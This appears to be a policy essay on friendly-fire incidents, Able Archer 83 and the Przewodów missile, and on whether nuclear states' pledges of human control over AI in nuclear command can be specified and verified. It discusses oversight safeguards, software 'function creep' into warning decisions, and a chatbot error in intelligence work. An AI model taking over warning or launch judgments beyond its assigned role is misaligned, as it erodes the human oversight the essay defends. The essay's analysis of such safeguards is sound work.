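Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, the third day of the war with Iran. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

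Nothing else is confirmed. "Air defences" suggests a missile battery, but unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. A later report said a single fighter shot down all three, but Janes, the defence publisher, described it as uncorroborated. It is also unclear whether the Americans' IFF was on. Abraham's 7 December round-up of friendly-fire losses, in *Iran war*, gives no findings from an investigation. The incident shows that allies fighting from the same airspace can still mistake each other, but until there are findings, it can't be used as evidence about whether links were to blame.

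Forces from the same country also make such mistakes. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators blamed rushed training and failed equipment. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft hit an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The Pentagon responded in part by replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". In an alliance, foreign equipment, separate codes and different rules add to the problem each country already has with its own forces.

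### Able Archer and the Soviet computer

An enemy can also misread the messages that allies send one another. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters staff held Able Archer 83, an exercise in moving from conventional to nuclear war. Few troops took part. The staff practised how commanders request permission to use nuclear weapons and how allied governments grant it, including new message procedures and consultation with cells in Washington and London. The Soviet Union was listening to these requests and replies, which an alliance has to send between capitals. A single country could rehearse much of the procedure inside one building.

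In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began looking for signs of a surprise attack in an operation known as RYAN, or VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It told its officers abroad to watch for indicators such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual drives to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported the alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them.

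This effort included a computer model, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a secret 1990 report that the US government released in 2015. The model weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors and scored Soviet power against a US score fixed at 100. Soviet analysts considered a score of 60 reasonably safe and one below 40 dangerously weak. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

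The score measured relative strength, which is a poor guide to whether the other side intends to attack. A falling score could still make ordinary events look sinister, and reports from abroad could not correct that impression because the officers writing them chose what to include with Moscow's fears in mind. When ten officers report the same indicator because the same office asked for it, their reports are not independent evidence. This is a common-cause error produced by people, and adding more embassies or allied spy services to the network would have made it worse.

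How close this came to war is disputed. The advisory board took the danger seriously, citing Soviet moves it considered highly unusual, including a higher state of alert for nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. It concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. The board thought his advice was right but based on instinct, because he did not know how frightened the Soviets might be.

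American intelligence agencies, however, judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. The historian Simon Miles reached a similar view from Eastern bloc records. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he argued that the intelligence services of the Soviet Union and its allies knew Able Archer was an exercise, and that RYAN was not yet a working warning system. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy inside NATO headquarters, has said he reported no preparations for an attack.

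The two sides disagree more about what an alert means than about what happened. Soviet officers could have known that they were watching an exercise and still have readied some aircraft, because Soviet planning had long allowed for an attack disguised as one. The alert is therefore good evidence of nervousness, but not evidence that anyone in Moscow was about to order a strike. The more alarming reading also requires NATO to have answered the Soviet alert with its own, and Perroots did not take that step.

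If Rupp is telling the truth, a spy may have been the most useful link between the two alliances that week, which is an odd argument for more connection. He was reporting from inside the headquarters, so he could describe what the staff there were actually doing, which neither intercepted messages nor lit windows could show.

### The missile in Przewodów

On the afternoon of 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press cited one unnamed American intelligence official in reporting that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, and withdrew the story the next day. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky also blamed Russia and called for action. If Russia had attacked Poland, the other NATO members might have had to treat it as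 an attack on them all.

The Polish foreign ministry announced that night that the missile was "Russian-made" and summoned the Russian ambassador. The description was accurate, but fragments showing where the missile was made could not establish who had fired it, because Ukraine's air defences and Russia's forces both used the Soviet-designed S-300.

Poland raised the readiness of some units but did not retaliate. Its leaders phoned allies and considered requesting formal consultation under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can do when it feels threatened. Joe Biden and other leaders, who were at a summit in Bali, met in the early hours, Polish time, and offered to help Poland investigate. Biden then told reporters that the missile's path made it unlikely to have come from Russia. NATO ambassadors met later that day, and the alliance's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said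 a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably caused the explosion and there was no sign of a deliberate attack. Poland decided it did not need the Article 4 consultation.

The consultation took less than a day. It slowed the response because no government wanted to act before the allies had compared what they knew, and several had information to share. A NATO surveillance aircraft over Poland had reportedly tracked the missile, and the Americans had their own data. A rule requiring a strike on Russia in response to any missile from the east would have led to an attack on the wrong country within minutes.

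Even so, information sharing remained incomplete. Zelensky continued for a time to deny that the missile was Ukrainian. In 2023 Polish media reported that experts working for the prosecutors had concluded it was a Ukrainian S-300, and that Ukraine had not supplied the evidence they asked for. Ukraine had reason to keep quiet about the accident, which had killed two citizens of Poland, a country whose help it needed.

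The circumstances also favoured patience. One missile had fallen on a farm, no others followed, and Poland lost nothing by waiting until morning, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 had a minute to decide and believed they were the target.

### When a link reduces error and when it spreads it

The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the battery had been better connected, and the Przewodów missile did less political damage because governments compared their data. But a link also lets more people act on a mistake. An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose one battery's crew fires half the time when its radar shows a missile that does not exist.

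| Arrangement | Chance that somebody fires |
|---|---|
| One battery, no links | 50% |
| Four batteries that all receive a copy of the false track | 94% |
| Four batteries, plus other radars that expose nine in ten false tracks before anyone fires | 9% |

The 94% assumes that the four crews decide independently (1 − 0.5⁴), and the last row multiplies it by the one in ten false tracks that are not caught. The second and third rows could use the same cables, but the cables carry independent observations in time only in the third.

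Allies therefore need to know where a track came from, what each other's machines will do with it, and whether a partner's silence means hostility or just a malfunction. Posey and Stenzel similarly write that interoperability means much more than connectivity, and that procedures, shared meanings and trust between people matter as well as equipment. The order to ready the launchers in Scharre's account is the sort of failure they have in mind, and common procedures could have dealt with it with little effort.

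National secrecy makes this harder. Zuber and Herr (2026) argue in *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, an Atlantic Council paper, that the main weakness of NATO surveillance is slow, selective sharing rather than a lack of sensors. Each of the alliance's 32 members runs its own intelligence process, and NATO cannot compel any of them to contribute. Zuber and Herr want shared cloud computing in which each country keeps ownership of its data, and they warn that buying new systems without common standards could add friction.

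Ukraine's Delta system, their example of good integration, reportedly cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from about 72 hours to about two minutes. In two minutes, an alliance could have warned a Patriot crew that the object on their screen was a Tornado, provided that the information was already on the network. The drawback is that two minutes would not have been enough for the telephone calls that followed Przewodów. Faster links are safest for questions that a second sensor can settle, such as whether an aircraft is friendly, and they help much less when allies have to work out who fired a missile and why.

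## Whether promises of human control can be made specific and checked

The allies who compared radar data after the explosion in Przewodów could check one another's claims, but rival nuclear powers mostly have to take each other's word that people control the weapons. The Arms Control Association lists such assurances from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. The other two are Israel and North Korea, whose law provides for an "automatic" strike.

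In October 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found no clear official position from Russia or India, though both countries have since taken one. It also found that no government had fully specified which actions must remain under human control, so what each promise covers depends on its wording.

### What each promise covers

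The table quotes the key words of seven promises and shows what each would allow if read literally. "Perimeter with a crew" means a version in which the duty officers could refuse to launch.

| Promise | Key words | Launch authority given in advance | Perimeter with a crew | Trigger with no crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Allowed | Doubtful | Ruled out |
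| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Allowed if the instructions count as the president's decision | Allowed on the same condition | Ruled out if it uses AI |
| China, November 2025 | Humans take "the ultimate responsibility" | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
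| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Allowed | Allowed | Hard to reconcile |
| US, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Allowed if the instructions count as the president's decision | Doubtful | Ruled out |

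Biden and Xi promised human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, which is one step in a launch. Software could still write the warning assessment, rank the options and transmit the order. The two leaders also did not specify who decides or when. A leader who armed a crewless trigger on Monday could claim to have made the decision then, even if the missiles launched on Thursday.

The phrase "informing and executing" covers the process from the first warning to the launch itself. The United States, Britain and France used these words in their 2022 pledge, and a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea repeated them almost exactly. Taken strictly, the pledge would be hard to meet even now, because satellites detect missiles and send the data automatically. A government can answer that detection is not a "critical" action, or that the crews who validate the data provide the human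 involvement. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command described AI as "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting "vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). If those data reach the president, human involvement in "informing" can only mean that people review what the software produces, and the pledge does not specify how carefully they must do so.

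"Positive human actions" has a narrower and firmer meaning. A person must act before a weapon is used, which rules out a system that launches unless someone stops it. But the person doesn't have to exercise any judgment, so an officer who turns a key exactly as drilled would meet the requirement. Section 1638 also applies only to carrying out a decision, not to the warning and advice behind it, and only to the effects of AI. A trigger made of seismic sensors and simple logic, as Perimeter apparently was, would fall outside its literal terms.

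No promise in the table rules out pre-delegation, because a commander given launch authority in advance is still a human. The American texts refer to the president's decisions, but Eisenhower's instructions pre-delegating authority were themselves a presidential decision, and officers would have carried them out by positive actions. Britain came closest to excluding pre-delegation in June 2022, when it promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Even that promise is hard to reconcile with a letter of last resort that leaves the choice to a submarine commander after the politicians are dead. India's published command structure is more specific than its pledge, since it names a political council as the only body that can authorise nuclear use.

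China's wording is aimed at "unauthorized actions", which would not include an automatic launch that its leaders had approved in advance. Russia's wording allows machines any role short of the decisive one. In 2011 a Russian general described Perimeter as on duty, so if it still operates, Moscow presumably considers it consistent with the pledge.

The wording of the American promise also changed slightly between 2022 and 2026. The Biden administration's version covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration dropped those four words and added "in all cases". The Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation, and it may be only that. But the old version literally required a person at every critical action, while the new one might require only one person at each stage.

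None of the seven promises sets a minimum time for the decision or requires the person to have any information that did not come through the software.

### What governments did when asked for more

On 1 December 2025, in its first vote on AI in nuclear command, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it, although seven of them endorse the principle of human control. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to a commentary by Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

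In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of whole command, control and communications systems, which is much broader than control of the launch decision. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control and oversight, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they were putting it into practice.

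Russia objected that the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France complained that the resolution left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. The only benefits the resolution mentions do concern disarmament, but that omission is a weak reason to reject a principle they had already endorsed. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a non-binding resolution. Pakistan objected that the resolution ignored risks outside the command systems and differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose.

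American opposition was part of a wider change in the US position on military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, warning of "a global governance regime". The General Assembly passed the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

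The nuclear resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. Elsewhere that year, governments made little progress. The United States and Russia both included their pledges in reports to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

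Talks on conventional weapons have gone into more detail. Su and colleagues explain that the Pentagon's directive calls for human judgment and avoids "human in the loop" because the phrase suggests constant contact with a weapon from launch to impact, which is rarely possible. Russia opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. In November 2026, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's article of the same title (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the agreement and left open whether the rules would be binding.

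These talks have at least produced a usable list. A 2024 UN report, which Su and colleagues summarise, lists what the people in charge of an autonomous weapon should have, including enough information about the weapon and the situation, and the ability to exercise judgment. They should also be able to limit the targets, area and duration, change the mission, and switch the system off. Perimeter would meet only some of these requirements, because Soviet leaders could limit its duration but could not switch it off once they lost contact with the bunker. The list is more useful than the word "control" because people can assess each item separately and dispute the result.

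### Ways to give the words content

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". Eight possible safeguards come up repeatedly in the debate or follow from past failures.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Faults, and uses of AI, that nobody has listed | Experts' time and access to secrets | That it took place, but probably not its findings |
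| Limits by function | Software that drifts from support into decisions | Slower staff work | Very little |
| Independent warning channel | One fault that makes several sensors seem to agree | Extra equipment and crews | That the sensors exist, but not how their data travel |
| Two-person rule | One reckless or mistaken leader | Delay, and a second person to protect | The law, but not the practice |
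| Tests of disagreement | Operators who accept whatever the screen shows | Crew time, and practice alarms that might look real | Published results, if the outsider trusts them |
| Logs | AI output that loses its label, and errors that nobody reports | Records that an enemy would want to steal | Whether anyone altered a record afterwards |
| Longer decision time | A launch on a false warning | Silo missiles that might not survive a real attack | A good deal, if the delay is physical |
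| Agreed rules among allies | One ally's error or weapon setting that commits the others | National freedom of action | A lot for allies, little for rivals |

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic check that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that every nuclear-armed country now needs one that takes AI into account. Reviewers could once assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment is central, but AI puts all three assumptions in doubt. The review would also have to cover much more than the launch system. The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship began in ordinary intelligence work, and a review confined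 to nuclear command would have missed it. Commercial models also change every few months, so a review could be out of date soon after reviewers finish it.

Limits by function would permit AI in some jobs and forbid it in others. More than 60 specialists who discussed this in Washington in February 2026 sorted the possible uses into eight groups, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They considered research on ageing warheads fairly safe but thought advice to a president could carry extreme risks. The federation suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as maintenance and finding software flaws, and guarding against "function creep". For example, a tool that summarises radar reports might later highlight the worrying ones and then give each a confidence rating. No single step looks like handing over a decision, but the software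 ends up doing the warning crew's job. The specialists also wanted AI companies to set their own red lines against the use of their systems in launch authority. A government could get around such a refusal by training its own model, though this would take longer and cost more.

An independent warning channel would provide the same kind of check that worked in November 1979, when staff at command posts that received raw sensor data could see that NORAD's display was wrong. If a model now interprets most of the data, at least one satellite and one radar should send data to people by a route that bypasses it. When the two routes give different results, officers will lose some minutes finding out why. A two-person rule would also work better if the second leader received the data that bypass the model.

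A military can measure whether operators are able to disagree with a machine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes testing systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and staging simulated attacks on the software. If trainers mixed false warnings with simulated attacks in exercises, they could check a modest standard fairly quickly. To show with 95% confidence that crews miss fewer than one false warning in 20, crews would have to catch 59 out of 59. The 1979 alarm began with a test scenario, so trainers should run these exercises on equipment that isn't connected to the live system.

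Logs would record what the software produced, what the person saw and how long they had to decide. The logs could show afterwards whether a briefing relied on a chatbot's guess. A government could publish a short digital fingerprint of each day's entries to let outsiders check the log later without reading it now. Changing any entry would change the fingerprint, so officials could not rewrite the record undetected after an incident. The method would not reveal events that nobody logged, and it would not help during a crisis.

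Of the eight, longer decision time would change the launch sequence most. At a forum before the December meeting of the ban treaty's parties, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that the speed of AI could squeeze out deliberation and chances to de-escalate (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). A panellist at the Washington meeting said that slow diplomatic channels can themselves calm a crisis. Faster software might save a few minutes, but a country that stored its warheads apart from its missiles would add hours or days, and would have to give up launch on warning. Su and colleagues hope that the danger of combining AI warnings with launch on warning could give governments a reason to talk, but they note that states seem to be holding on to that posture more firmly.

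Allies have an easier task because they already exercise together and can look at one another's equipment. They could agree to mark every track with its source and to announce when a weapon is in automatic mode. After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, such rules seem worth giving up some national discretion.

### Whether anyone could verify a limit on software

Sceptics doubt that any limit on software can be part of an arms control agreement. Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and take years to build, but a single line of code may determine whether a system waits for a person. Operators could replace the approved program within hours of an inspection. If the program is a trained model, even an honest inspection would reveal little, since nobody can tell from the model's internal numbers how it will behave in a crisis. Governments would also be unwilling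 to show such code to an enemy. The presence of a human crew does not prove human control if the officers have orders to follow every instruction on the screen.

Supporters of safeguards concede much of this. The federation acknowledges in its proposal for a risk framework that countries may be unable to verify human control of each other's weapons. Specialists at the Washington meeting doubted that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, would work for AI, partly because private companies rather than governments develop most of it. The sceptics add that a promise that cannot be checked restrains only governments that intend to keep it. Su and colleagues warn that fear of being left behind may push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces, and a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have good reason for that fear.

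A country benefits from its own safeguards whatever its rival does, because launching on a false alarm would probably get it destroyed. The United States put coded locks on its weapons in Europe without a treaty or foreign inspectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two rivals has a 1% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 2%. If one country cuts its own risk to 0.1% and the other does nothing, the combined chance falls to about 1.1%, which makes both safer without requiring either to trust the other.

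The outside inspectors could also be American. GAO audited NORAD's computers for Congress after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and auditors with security clearances could examine logs and test results in the same way. Their findings would not convince Moscow or Beijing, but Congress could use them to check whether the military was following section 1638.

This reply works best for safeguards that leave a country's ability to retaliate intact, such as reviews, tests and separate warning channels. It is weaker for longer decision time, because a government may believe that a rival would exploit the delay, and will want proof that the rival has accepted the same one. But the sceptics' objection is also weaker here, because inspectors can see whether a missile carries a warhead, even though they cannot see whether a program waits for a human. American and Russian inspectors checked this at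 each other's bases under the New START treaty until the visits stopped in 2020. The treaty expired in 2026.
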